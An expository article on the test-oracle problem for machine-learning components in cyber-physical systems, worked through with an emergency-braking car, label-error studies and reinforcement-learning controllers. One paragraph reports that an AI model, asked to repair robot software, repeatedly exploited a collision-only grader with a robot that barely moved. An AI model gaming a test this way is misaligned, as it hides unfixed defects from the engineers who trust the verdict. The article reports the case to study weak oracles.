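# The test oracle problem for machine-learning components in cyber-physical systems

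## What a test oracle is and what testing assumes about it

A test oracle is any procedure that decides whether what a system did in a test was acceptable. For a payroll program, the oracle can be a sheet of salaries that an accountant worked out by hand, but for a car that brakes by itself, the choice of oracle is much less obvious. The oracle problem arises when no such procedure exists or when using it requires too many resources. William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978, and components that learn their behaviour from data have since made the problem harder to avoid. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) defines the problem with machine-learning components as its example of systems whose correct output is not readily known.

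### The loop, and a car that brakes

Cars, aircraft, drones and robots are cyber-physical systems. Lee's *Cyber Physical Systems* (2008) defines these as integrations of computation with physical processes, usually with feedback in both directions. A sensor takes a measurement, software computes a response, and a motor or brake carries it out, which changes the physical world and therefore the next measurement. A learned component is a part of this loop whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules.

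Learned components can appear at more than one point in the loop. In the emergency-braking system of *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), a neural network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from a camera image. A controller trained by trial and error then uses that distance and the car's speed to set the braking force.

Automatic emergency braking is a good running example because the physics is simple. The system brakes when a collision is about to occur and the driver has not reacted or has reacted too slowly (*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023). Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia modelled a version that includes a camera, an obstacle detector built on deep neural networks, a braking controller and the vehicle (*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, 2017).

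Take a car of that kind whose detector looks for pedestrians. It travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, and a pedestrian stands still in its lane 30 m ahead. The camera gives 10 frames a second, so the car covers about 1.4 m between frames. Full braking is 7 m/s². If the brakes reach full force at once, the stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 13.8 \text{ m}.$$

That leaves 16.2 m, or a little under 1.2 seconds, for the detector and controller to start braking. At 10 frames a second, this is about eleven frames.

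### Accepting and rejecting

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, is the standard survey of the field. It defines testing as stimulating a system and observing its response. Stimuli include explicit inputs, sensor readings, device states and configuration. Responses include outputs and anything else a tester can measure, such as execution time or heat.

The breadth matters for physical systems. Lee points out that a C program can execute exactly as the language prescribes and still miss a deadline, because the language doesn't define timing. If the braking car issues the right command half a second late, it has already travelled another 7 m.

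An oracle $D$ is then a partial function from a sequence of stimuli and responses to true (accept) or false (reject). It is partial because it may have no verdict for some tests. For example, an oracle that compares the detector's output with boxes that people drew around pedestrians gives no verdict on a frame that nobody labelled. Barr and colleagues also allow a probabilistic version, which returns a number between 0 and 1.

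To describe how good an oracle is, they imagine an ideal one, $G$, that gives the right verdict on every test. They call it the ground truth, and concede that nobody can know it in any but the most trivial cases. (In machine learning the same phrase usually means something humbler, namely the answer that people treat as correct, such as a human label.) Two properties follow, for any test $a$:

- $D$ is **sound** if $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$. Whatever it accepts really is correct, so it misses no faults.
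- $D$ is **complete** if $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$. It accepts everything that is correct, so it raises no false alarms.

An oracle can trivially avoid missing faults by rejecting every test, or avoid false alarms by accepting every test, but it is difficult to come close to achieving both.

*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) reports that engineers mostly aim for completeness and rarely achieve soundness. Soundness usually fails because the oracle observes only some of the outputs and misses faults that appear in the others. Completeness also fails, often because the oracle is too precise. For example, an oracle that expects 1⅓ will reject 1.3334, even in an application where the difference doesn't matter.

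People build the oracle too, so it can have faults of its own. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a study of a benchmark for AI agents, points out that every test run uses the oracle without testing it, so its faults go unnoticed. The study's remedy is to plant faults in the oracle and measure what happens.

### Weyuker's oracle assumption

Most writing on testing assumes that a tester can tell whether an output is right. Elaine Weyuker called this the oracle assumption, and in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) she argued that it is often unrealistic. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if one exists in theory but working out the correct output is too difficult in practice. Testers can still learn a good deal by running such a program, so the term is stronger than what she means by it.

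She describes three classes of such programs:

- Programs that people wrote in order to find the answer. Had they known it, they would not have needed the program.
- Programs that produce more output than anyone can check. The camera in the braking example delivers 36,000 frames in an hour, and the detector has an output for each of them.
- Programs whose tester has a misconception. The tester believes that an oracle is available, but is in fact comparing the output with a misreading of the specification.

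The misconception is probably the hardest of these to notice, because the tests run and the verdicts look normal. I would not rank them by how common they are.

A tester who does not know the right output can still have what Weyuker calls a partial oracle, which can recognise some wrong outputs. If a program reports a large company's total assets as $300, the tester knows that the figure is wrong without knowing the true one.

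Another of her examples is a sine routine that has to compute sin 42°. A tester who knows that sin 30° is 0.5 and sin 45° is about 0.7071 can place the answer between them, because sine increases over that range. The curve also bends downward, so the answer lies above the straight line joining those two points, which raises the lower bound to about 0.6657. The true value is about 0.6691. An output of 0.75 therefore fails, but 0.70 passes even though it is also wrong. In the terms of Barr and colleagues, this oracle is complete but not sound, because it never rejects a correct output but accepts every wrong output within the bounds.

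The other substitute is a pseudo-oracle, which Barr and colleagues trace to Davis and Weyuker. It is a program written separately for the same task, perhaps by another team or in another programming language. The tester runs both programs on the same input and treats disagreement as a sign that at least one is wrong.

### Four places to get a verdict

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them into four groups by where the verdict comes from.

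| Group | Source of the verdict | Publications | For the braking car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal statement of what the system should do | 317 | A rule that the car stops before it reaches the pedestrian |
| Derived | Documentation, earlier or independent versions, or relations between runs | 245 | The previous release of the detector, run on the same frames |
| Implicit | General knowledge that applies to nearly any program | 76 | The software crashed |
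| Human | A person, for want of an automated oracle | 56 | An engineer watches the video |

Research in the human group mostly tries to reduce the person's work, for instance with shorter tests or more readable inputs.

Implicit oracles take the least effort, but they catch few functional failures in control software. Menghi and Gaaloul (2019), in *Generating Automated and Online Test Oracles for Simulink Models*, note that most violations of functional requirements do not lead to a crash. Similarly, a pedestrian detector that misses the only pedestrian in view returns an empty list without crashing. That list is a valid output, and it would be correct on an empty road.

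### Where conventional control software gets its expected outputs

Engineers who write conventional control software have mostly relied on specified oracles, which work fairly well. One common form is the requirements table. *Search-based Testing of Simulink Models with Requirements Tables* (Formica, George and colleagues, 2025) describes the version in Simulink, a modelling tool common in the car industry. Each row has a precondition and a postcondition, and optionally a duration for which the precondition must hold before the postcondition applies. Engineers used similar tables for the space shuttle and for the shutdown system of the Darlington nuclear station in Canada. One of the paper's cruise-control requirements is, in effect, that thirty seconds after the desired speed changes, the actual speed must be within 3 km/h of it and stay there.

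A small example comes from Babikian, Di Sandro and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables*. The system is an automatic gearbox. The requirement is that whenever the throttle is between 0 and 100% and the brake torque between 0 and 325 lb·ft, the engine speed is at most 4650 rpm. Part of one simulated run looks like this:

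| Time (s) | Throttle (%) | Brake torque (lb·ft) | Engine speed (rpm) | Requirement holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.40 | 99.50 | 173.76 | 4426.50 | yes |
| 5.72 | 98.82 | 180.52 | 4547.49 | yes |
| 6.04 | 97.76 | 187.28 | 4660.00 | no |
| 6.36 | 96.31 | 194.04 | 4764.85 | no |

The requirement has to hold at every step, so the run fails. Testers can reach this verdict without working out what the engine speed should have been at 6.04 seconds, because throttle, torque and engine speed are quantities an engineer can name and put limits on.

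Once the table exists, a computer can do much of the rest. Formica and colleagues paired versions of three models with versions of their tables, and their search program found an input that broke a requirement in 51 of the 60 pairs. In several of the other nine, no such input existed. The range of things to specify doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle either, since Menghi and Gaaloul could express all 98 requirements of 11 industrial models in their formal language. But the limits in the table may be wrong. Babikian and colleagues deal with cases where engineers have concluded that the requirement is at fault and not the system. One possible repair to the gearbox requirement raises the limit to 4800 rpm, which makes the same run pass.

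The other common source is a reference model. Engineers build the controller as an executable model and then generate code from it. *Get Confidence In Generated Code* (Sexton, 2014) describes back-to-back testing, in which engineers run the same inputs through the model and the code and compare the results. They set a small tolerance beforehand because rounding differs between the two. Current documentation from MathWorks, which makes Simulink, describes comparing the results at every time step and says that ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, recommends back-to-back testing.

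Unlike a table, a reference model supplies an exact expected output for any input. But as Sexton points out, comparing the code with the model only establishes that the two agree. If the model brakes too late, code that matches it will also brake too late and still pass the test. The model therefore needs its own oracle, for which engineers go back to the requirements.

### The training program, the trained model and the vehicle

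Engineers usually have no such model to start from when they build a learned detector. They write a training program, which produces the detector. This makes it easy to be vague about what a test is testing. The formal set-up in Dreossi and colleagues separates the things a test could target. A learning algorithm uses labelled examples to select a classifier $f: X \to Y$, which then runs inside a simulated system with its own states and inputs.

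The training program is ordinary software with ordinary bugs. For example, it might pair some images with the wrong labels. Parts of it also have ordinary oracles. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) lists separate layers of tests for the data and for the pipeline that processes it, and a test can check that every image has a label without defining what a pedestrian is. But the program's final output is a large set of numerical parameters whose right values nobody knows, so the program belongs to Weyuker's class of programs that exist to find the answer.

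The trained model is a function from an image to a list of detections. Testers usually run it on labelled images and count its errors. The error rate of a yes-or-no classifier is $(fp + fn)/l$, where $fp$ is the number of false detections, $fn$ the number of misses and $l$ the number of test images. For a network that estimates distance, testers measure the average error instead, such as the 0.56 m on test images in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. These figures cover only labelled images, but Dreossi and colleagues note that there are $256^{1000 \times 600 \times 3}$ possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels.

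For the whole vehicle, the test is a drive or a simulation, and the oracle can ask whether the car stopped in time.

A verdict on one of these does not determine the verdict on the others. A correct training program will produce a poor detector if the data contain hardly any pedestrians at night, and a faulty program may produce a detector good enough that nobody suspects the fault. The car in the example can still stop if its detector misses the pedestrian in the first frame but finds him in the second. Testers can use familiar kinds of oracle for the vehicle and much of the training code, but *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* states that the trained model has no complete specification and that its expected output is unknown for most inputs.

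## Why learned perception lacks exact expected outputs

A pedestrian detector receives pixel values rather than named quantities such as throttle or engine speed, and nobody has managed to write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is why engineers use machine learning for the task.

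In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) describes the correct answer as a usually unknown function of the image. Testers have its values for only some images, and they get most of those values by asking people.

The people who label images first have to agree on what a pedestrian is. KITTI, a widely used collection of street images filmed from a car, has separate classes for pedestrians, sitting people and cyclists, which leaves it unclear where someone on a scooter belongs. One of the 20 experts interviewed for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) raised this example. The experts came from six companies and four research institutes. A labelling guideline can settle the scooter case, but another expert noted that nobody can write guidelines for situations that are still unknown.

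### Labels are human judgements

Even with an agreed definition, annotators can differ over a reflection in a shop window or a pair of legs behind a parked van. Klugmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity*, measured how often people disagree with such labels. They had a commercial service draw boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users in daylight street scenes from European cities, then showed each of the 32,711 boxes to 20 people and asked whether they saw a human being. The most common answer was yes for 83.4% of the boxes, no for 8.1% and "can't solve" for 8.5%, so the crowd did not confirm the label for about one box in six. The respondents were gamers who answered in exchange for in-game currency, and some may have been careless, but carelessness alone would not easily change the most common of 20 answers.

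Missing labels are harder to find than doubtful ones, because someone has to search the whole image. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), several annotators marked every person they could find in 1,497 KITTI images with 896 pedestrian labels. For each box, at least 11 people then said whether it showed a real human, and at least 11 said what the person was doing. Multiplying the share who saw a human by the share who saw someone standing or walking gives a probability that the box contains a pedestrian.

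Their default count covers boxes with a probability of at least 0.5 and a height of at least 25 pixels, outside the regions that KITTI deliberately leaves unlabelled. By that count the original labels had 384 errors: 228 pedestrians with no label and 156 with a badly placed box. But the count is very sensitive to these choices. The table gives the number of pedestrians with no label at all, from the same images and the same answers:

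| Minimum height of the box | Outside unlabelled regions, probability ≥ 0.5 | Outside unlabelled regions, probability ≥ 0.8 | Whole image, probability ≥ 0.5 | Whole image, probability ≥ 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 341 | 121 | 683 | 272 |
| 25 pixels | 228 | 97 | 454 | 218 |
| 40 pixels | 91 | 42 | 157 | 83 |

The number of overlooked pedestrians is therefore anywhere from 42 to 683. The number of wrong labels depends on how small and how doubtful a figure can be and still count as a pedestrian. Annotators disagreed most about boxes that showed distant people, poor light, or crowds in which people blocked one another from view.

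A year later, the same group extended the work to four datasets and all their object classes in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026). Experts checked samples of the images for objects that the labels had missed. KITTI's original labels missed 41.5% of visible objects, and the new labels missed 11.6%. For Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, the figures were 11.1% and 3.8%.

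The KITTI figure somewhat overstates the problem because it includes objects in regions that KITTI's labels were never meant to cover. Most of the missing objects are also small or doubtful. In a direct comparison of old and new labels, the missing objects amount to 57.4% of KITTI's original total, but this drops to 2.4% when only objects at least 40 pixels high and with a probability of at least 0.8 are counted. Labels therefore seem fairly dependable for pedestrians who are large in the image and clearly visible, and much less so for distant ones.

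### Where a box ends

The detector also has to say where the pedestrian is, usually with a rectangular box. Testers compare the predicted box $A$ with the labelled box $B$ by their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If a pedestrian's labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels. Together they cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000 pixels, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6. A tester who requires an IoU of at least 0.5 will count the pedestrian as found, but one who requires 0.7 will count the same output as a miss.

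For a sideways shift of $s$ pixels and a box $w$ pixels wide, the IoU is $(w-s)/(w+s)$. With the 40-pixel box, a threshold of 0.5 tolerates a shift of 13 pixels and a threshold of 0.7 tolerates 7. Distant pedestrians have smaller boxes, which tolerate much smaller shifts. If the box is 12 pixels wide and 30 tall, a shift of 3 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.6. Such boxes are common. In the two driving datasets compared in *Descriptor* (2026), the paper that introduces the LYNRED road dataset, more than 35% of the labelled people are 29 pixels tall or smaller.

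Human annotators don't reproduce each other's boxes exactly either. For *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), annotators redrew 50,000 boxes without seeing the originals, and the average IoU between old and new was 0.87. On the 40-pixel box, that corresponds to a sideways shift of just under 3 pixels. *LATTE* (2019), on labelling laser-scanner point clouds, reports a similar IoU of 86.0% between KITTI's boxes and an expert's. *A Dataset for Provident Vehicle Detection at Night* (2021) measures its experts' boxes against the average of those boxes, because there was no true box to compare them with.

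Some differences between annotators come from convention rather than imprecise drawing. In the 2025 KITTI study, Penquitt and colleagues found that some annotators boxed only the visible part of a half-hidden person, while others estimated the whole body. If a parked car hides the lower half of the pedestrian in the example, the first convention gives a box of 40 by 50 pixels and the second gives a box of 40 by 100, so their IoU is 0.5.

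IoU also probably does not measure what people care about. *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error* (2022) cites experiments in which crowd workers accepted boxes with an IoU below 0.5. A detector can therefore fail the usual 0.5 threshold with a box that a person would accept.

### Images that nobody has labelled

So far we have assumed that someone has labelled the image. A tester who runs the detector on a new street, or on an image from a generative model, starts without a label. A simulator can produce the label along with the image, but a road camera records only the image.

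The obvious remedy is to label the new images by hand, and the 2025 KITTI study measured how much labour this takes. The procedure that needed the least labour took 44 seconds to draw a box and another 38 to ask 11 people whether it showed a pedestrian. The most careful procedure took 104 and 125 seconds for the same steps, nearly four minutes in total.

With one pedestrian in each of the braking car's 36,000 frames, labelling an hour of driving would take about 820 hours by the faster procedure and about 2,290 by the careful one. Labellers could save much of that time by skipping nearly identical frames, but then they would not notice a detector that loses the pedestrian for a few frames. The faster procedure can also add errors. When Penquitt and colleagues used low-quality answers to correct KITTI's labels, they introduced more errors than they removed.

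Software can help by suggesting where labels may be missing, but it fails to find many of the missing labels. Depending on the settings, up to 66% of the missing or misplaced pedestrian labels were not found by any method in the study. The suggestions came from object detectors, which rarely predicted small boxes because their training data contained few small pedestrians. A detector under test may well miss small pedestrians too.

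### One wrong frame and the permitted error rate

Suppose the label is certainly correct and the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame. The output is wrong, but whether the test has failed depends on the requirement, which for a learned detector often sets an acceptable error rate.

Pai works this out for an aircraft that taxis at an airport while a camera looks for No Entry signs. The safety assessment allows the learned component to overlook a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. It gets 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if it detects it in at least 6 of them, so it fails if it misses 7 or more. If it misses each image with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

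$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}.$$

This reaches the limit of 0.0002 when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, where the sum is about 0.00005.

A detector that barely meets this requirement will miss at least one of the 12 images in $1 - 0.9^{12}$, or about 72%, of its encounters with a sign. An oracle that rejects every run with a missed image would reject most runs of a detector that meets the requirement. The same reasoning applies to the braking car, which has about eleven frames to detect the pedestrian.

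As Pai notes, however, a trained network that no longer changes will always give the same output for the same image. A tester can therefore reproduce the miss, and in ordinary software a reproducible wrong output is a bug. The chance in Pai's calculation comes from which images the camera takes, not from the network. The same miss is therefore both a repeatable error and part of a permitted 10%, and the tester cannot determine from the label alone which of these should decide the verdict.

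The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent. This seems optimistic for images taken moments apart, since glare that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. In the worst case, the misses all fall on the same signs. The component would then overlook 10% of signs, 500 times the limit, while its miss rate per image would still be exactly 0.1.

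### Attempts to say what a detector must see

Even without a rule for pedestrians, engineers can try to state which pedestrians the detector must find, for example by starting from the car's braking distance. *Descriptor* cites US regulations under which a car at 100 km/h must detect a pedestrian at 50 m or more, and converts that distance into a height in the image. (With the 7 m/s² of the running example, the car would need 55 m to stop, so the 50 m figure assumes somewhat harder braking.) At 50 m, a child 100 cm tall is 16.5 or 23.3 pixels high, depending on the sensor. This gives a clear minimum size, but pedestrians this small are among those that KITTI's annotators most often left out, so the labels are least reliable near the smallest size the detector must handle.

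Hu and colleagues start from human eyesight instead. Their principle is that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's either. To make this testable, they needed to know how much change people tolerate:

1. They altered photographs in eight ways, such as adding frost, blur or noise, and scored each alteration from 0 (no visible harm) to 1 with a standard measure of image quality.
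2. About 2,000 people saw original and altered images for 200 milliseconds each and said whether they showed a car.
3. For each kind of alteration, they looked for the score at which human accuracy fell significantly. For frost this was 0.84.

The network must therefore be at least as accurate on images altered within the tolerated range as on the originals. A second version of this requirement needs no labels because it is based on how often the network's output for an altered image matches its output for the original.

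None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. For one common network, ResNet50, the estimated loss of accuracy under noise was 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. This estimate is compatible with no loss at all, so the test did not establish whether the network complied. For some alterations, several networks did slightly better than the second version requires, but again without enough certainty to pass.

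This is probably the most careful attempt to turn "a person would have seen it" into something a computer can check, but it is not enough to judge the braking car. The participants judged whether a picture showed a car, and did not look for pedestrians or draw boxes. The tolerated range also depends on the images. For frost, it was only 0.61 in a second dataset with much lower resolution, and Hu and colleagues say that each new kind of image needs its own experiment. The requirement also concerns average accuracy, so it cannot show whether the output for any single frame is correct.

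Human performance is not a fixed standard either. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) collects typical distances at which people notice objects on a track, which range from 147 to 600 m for an adult-sized target and from 106 to 320 m for a child-sized one. A requirement that the machine match a human would still have to specify the conditions.

### The labelled test set as an oracle

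Developers normally hold back part of their labelled images for testing, so one could object that they already have an oracle. Liem and Panichella (2020) grant in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them* that there is arguably no oracle problem while developers train and evaluate a system on such data, because the dataset includes the desired output for every image. Seca (2021) treats the data as the oracle in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*.

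The objection is right about one quantity, the average error over images drawn in the same way as the test set. Pai calculates how many images it takes to estimate this. To be within $\epsilon$ of the true error rate, except with probability $\delta$, a tester needs

$$\eta \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

independent images. With $\epsilon = 0.012$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this comes to 26,393. A carmaker can afford to label that many. They would have to come from many different drives, however, since 44 minutes of continuous video contains as many frames but nowhere near as many independent ones.

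The average also holds only for the labels in use. In their 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors on KITTI against both the original and the new labels, using average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed and false detections. With the new labels, YOLOv8-L, which was trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from 74.7 to 26.7. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. Penquitt and colleagues describe rankings as largely stable across their four datasets, but on KITTI the best detector depended on the labels. They explain that the new labels turned some of Grounding DINO's apparent false detections into correct ones, while detectors like YOLOv8-L had adapted to the original labels. Testing on a held-out set with the original labels could not have revealed this adaptation.

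The test set contains no expected output for a new image. It supports a prediction that the detector will be right on, say, 90% of similar images, but it cannot show whether the detector is right about this one. Liem and Panichella accept this too, and say that the oracle problem returns as soon as the system receives unseen data. The new images may also differ from those in the test set. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) note in *Machine Learning Testing* that test data usually do not fully represent future data, and one of the experts whom Saeeda and colleagues interviewed said that most datasets show sunny conditions.

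Rare cases hardly affect the average even when the test set includes them. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a person in a wheelchair at night. A set of 26,393 images would contain two or three of these. Missing all of them would raise a detector's measured miss rate by about 0.0001, far below the tolerance of 0.012.

The average miss rate also ignores harm, because it weights every miss equally. A missed pedestrian on the far pavement counts as much as one in the car's lane. Ten misses spread over ten drives produce the same miss rate as ten in a row in front of one pedestrian, but in the second case the braking car has about one frame left to react.

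## Why learned control lacks a single correct output

A controller selects the car's next action, and many actions are acceptable, whereas a pedestrian detector has one true scene to describe, even if people disagree about the details.

In the running example, the pedestrian is 30 m ahead and the car needs 13.8 m to stop, which leaves 16.2 m. At 13.9 m/s, the car covers that distance in $16.2 / 13.9 \approx 1.17$ seconds, so it avoids the collision if it starts full braking at any moment before then.

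| Braking starts after | Distance covered by then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | Stops 16.2 m short |
| 0.5 s | 7.0 m | Stops 9.2 m short |
| 1.0 s | 13.9 m | Stops 2.3 m short |
| 1.1 s | 15.3 m | Stops 0.9 m short |
| 1.2 s | 16.7 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 2.6 m/s |

The car doesn't have to brake fully either. A constant 3.3 m/s² from the start also stops it with 0.7 m to spare.

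Suppose a tester uses back-to-back testing to compare the learned controller with a reference controller that brakes after 0.5 seconds. A car that brakes after 1.1 seconds stops 8.3 m farther than the reference, which is acceptable, but one that brakes after 1.2 seconds hits the pedestrian. To set a tolerance that separates these two runs, the tester has to know where the pedestrian is, and with that information it is simpler to check whether the car stopped before reaching the pedestrian.

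*Design and Evaluation of Test Oracles for Control-CPS and Reinforcement Learning Software* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft, which can fly from Hong Kong to New York in infinitely many acceptable ways, whereas conventional software usually has one correct output for a given input. Averaging several good runs does not produce a reference, because if one drone passes a mast on the left and another on the right, the average of their paths may go through the mast.

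### Each action changes the next input

A tester can replay recorded frames to a detector because its output doesn't affect the next frame. But a controller's output affects what the camera sees next, so two runs soon can't be compared step by step.

One car in the table starts full braking after 0.5 seconds and another after 1.0. At 1.5 seconds, the first is just under 13 m from the pedestrian and moving at 6.9 m/s, while the second is 10 m away and moving at 10.4 m/s. If both controllers then reduce braking to half force, the first car needs another 6.8 m to stop and the second needs 15.5 m. The same command at the same moment therefore lets the first car stop in time but causes the second to hit the pedestrian.

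Judging each action in its own situation doesn't fully solve the oracle problem. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser et al., 2022) describes a system with two states. From either state, the system can go straight to the goal or move to the other state. If the controller only has to reach the goal eventually, moving to the other state is acceptable, since the goal is still reachable from there. But a controller that makes this choice in both states goes back and forth forever, even though each of its actions is part of some successful plan.

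Runs of the same test can also differ by chance, because some simulators are non-deterministic and some controllers choose actions at random. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes both sources of chance by fixing the key that determines the simulator's random numbers and making the controller always take its most likely action. This makes a test repeatable, but the tester sees only one of the runs the controller could have produced.

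*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) allows for variation between runs. To find out how a car would drive without other traffic, its experiments run the same scenario 10 times and use the path with the smallest maximum distance from the others as the reference. This path is typical, but another may be just as good.

### Goals that conflict

Braking as early and as hard as possible leaves the most room in front of a pedestrian, but it is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous if another car is following closely. Acceptable test runs can therefore differ in quality, and often none is best in every respect.

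Zhang illustrates this with two controllers that balance an inverted pendulum. Controller A takes 10 seconds on average to steady it, with a worst overshoot of 15 degrees. Controller B takes 15 seconds, with a worst overshoot of 5 degrees. A tester could combine the two goals into one score by counting each degree of overshoot as $w$ seconds. A then scores $10 + 15w$ and B scores $15 + 5w$ (lower is better), so B wins if $w$ is greater than 0.5. But someone has to choose $w$, and a worse score wouldn't make a controller incorrect.

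A test that checks only one of the goals can pass a system that fails the others. For example, a car that brakes constantly would pass a test that checks only whether it runs over pedestrians. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for the automated repair of robot software, graded ten of its first fifteen cases only on whether the robot avoided a collision, so a robot that never moved would pass. The benchmark's developers predicted that a patch could exploit this without fixing the defect, then confirmed it with a robot that travelled $1.2 \times 10^{-18}$ m. An AI model produced the same exploit unprompted in all five attempts.

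### Failures that no controller could avoid

A pedestrian who steps out 10 m ahead of the car is already inside its stopping distance. Even if the car brakes fully from the first instant, it hits him at about 7.3 m/s. Unless the car could have steered around him, this crash is not evidence of a fault in the controller.

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, found that most studies did not consider whether a failure was avoidable. One study counted every collision as critical, but later inspection showed that the pedestrian was responsible for some of the collisions.

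Steinmetz and colleagues make avoidability part of the definition of a bug. They treat a controller as a policy $\pi$, a rule that picks an action in each state $s$. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is how well the policy does from $s$ onwards, by whatever measure the tester chooses, and $V^{*}(s)$ is the best that any policy could do from there. The state $s$ is a bug in $\pi$ if

$$|V^{\pi}(s) - V^{*}(s)| > 0.$$

To test for crashes, let $V$ be 1 if the car avoids a crash and 0 if it doesn't. With the pedestrian at 30 m, a policy that waits 1.2 seconds scores 0 when 1 was possible, so the state is a bug. With the pedestrian at 10 m, every policy scores 0, so there is no bug. This verdict depends on how $V$ is defined. If $V$ is instead the speed of impact, a policy that doesn't brake for the pedestrian at 10 m hits him at 13.9 m/s when 7.3 m/s was possible, so the same state is a bug.

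$V^{*}(s)$ is usually unknown, because finding it means solving the control problem optimally, and learned policies are most useful for problems where that is infeasible. Steinmetz and colleagues examined whether easily computed estimates of $V^{*}(s)$ could help. An optimistic estimate does not help on its own, since a policy may fall short of it simply because no policy can reach it. To confirm a bug, the tester has to find an alternative that does better from the same state. Every bug this oracle confirms is real, but it misses a bug whenever the search fails to find a better alternative.

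The search can reuse what the tester already knows about other states. *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues, 2024) uses an oracle of this kind. If the goal is reachable from state $s$ at a cost of at most 5, and the lowest cost from state $t$ is at least 2 less than from $s$, then the goal is reachable from $t$ at a cost of at most 3. A policy that reaches the goal from $t$ at a cost of 4 therefore has a bug there, and the tester can detect it without knowing the optimal cost.

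*Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing such policies, uses a simpler comparison, in which a policy that succeeds in a hard case should also succeed in an easier version of it. In Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole, the easier version starts with the pole closer to vertical. The tests found over 100 cases where the policy succeeded from the harder start but failed from the easier one. This is good evidence that the failures were avoidable, provided that starting closer to vertical is in fact easier.

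For cars, physics offers a rougher test. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, look at the last two seconds before a simulated collision. They label the collision avoidable if, at any sampled instant, the car had at least 5 m of room to the side or more clear road ahead than

$$\frac{v^2}{2 \times 6.5} + 1.5 \text{ m}.$$

When the simulator's built-in controller drove at up to 60 mph, 24% to 40% of the collisions counted as avoidable under this rule, depending on which of three methods generated them. At 48 mph, the range was 31% to 80%.

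Part of that increase may come from the rule itself. At 60 mph (26.8 m/s), the rule requires 56.8 m of clear road, but a car at constant speed covers only 53.6 m in two seconds. A car that drove straight into a stationary obstacle would therefore fail the braking condition even if the obstacle had been in view for ten seconds. At 48 mph, the rule requires 36.9 m and the car covers 42.9 m, so the same collision would count as avoidable. Ghazal and colleagues describe their thresholds as heuristics and the label as weak evidence of a correctable weakness, which seems right.

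Regulators have chosen a more lenient standard than the best possible policy. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) explain in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* that the threshold for "preventable" is the simulated performance of a skilled and attentive human driver. If the pedestrian appears 20 m ahead, an ideal controller stops in 13.8 m, but a driver who takes one second to react needs 27.7 m. Steinmetz and colleagues' definition would make a collision here a bug, even though it would not count as preventable if that driver were the standard. De Gelder and Op den Camp also allow for chance in the simulated driver's performance, so they have to choose how likely the driver must be to avoid a collision before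 it counts as preventable.

### Reinforcement learning adds another layer

Many learned controllers are trained by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Testers of these controllers have to check that the training program is correct, as well as that the controller behaves acceptably. The training program lets the controller act in a simulator, receives a reward after each action, and adjusts the controller so that it collects more reward over time.

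The training program outputs a controller, and Zhang points out that legitimate controllers aren't unique either. Both correct and faulty training software could have produced either of the pendulum controllers.

One of the real bugs that Zhang collected, from the history of the well-known training library Stable Baselines3, is a wrong sign in one line of code. The affected term should encourage the controller to keep trying varied actions, but the wrong sign makes it discourage them. The program still produces a controller without crashing. That controller may be worse, but a tester who has never seen a better one has little reason to suspect the code.

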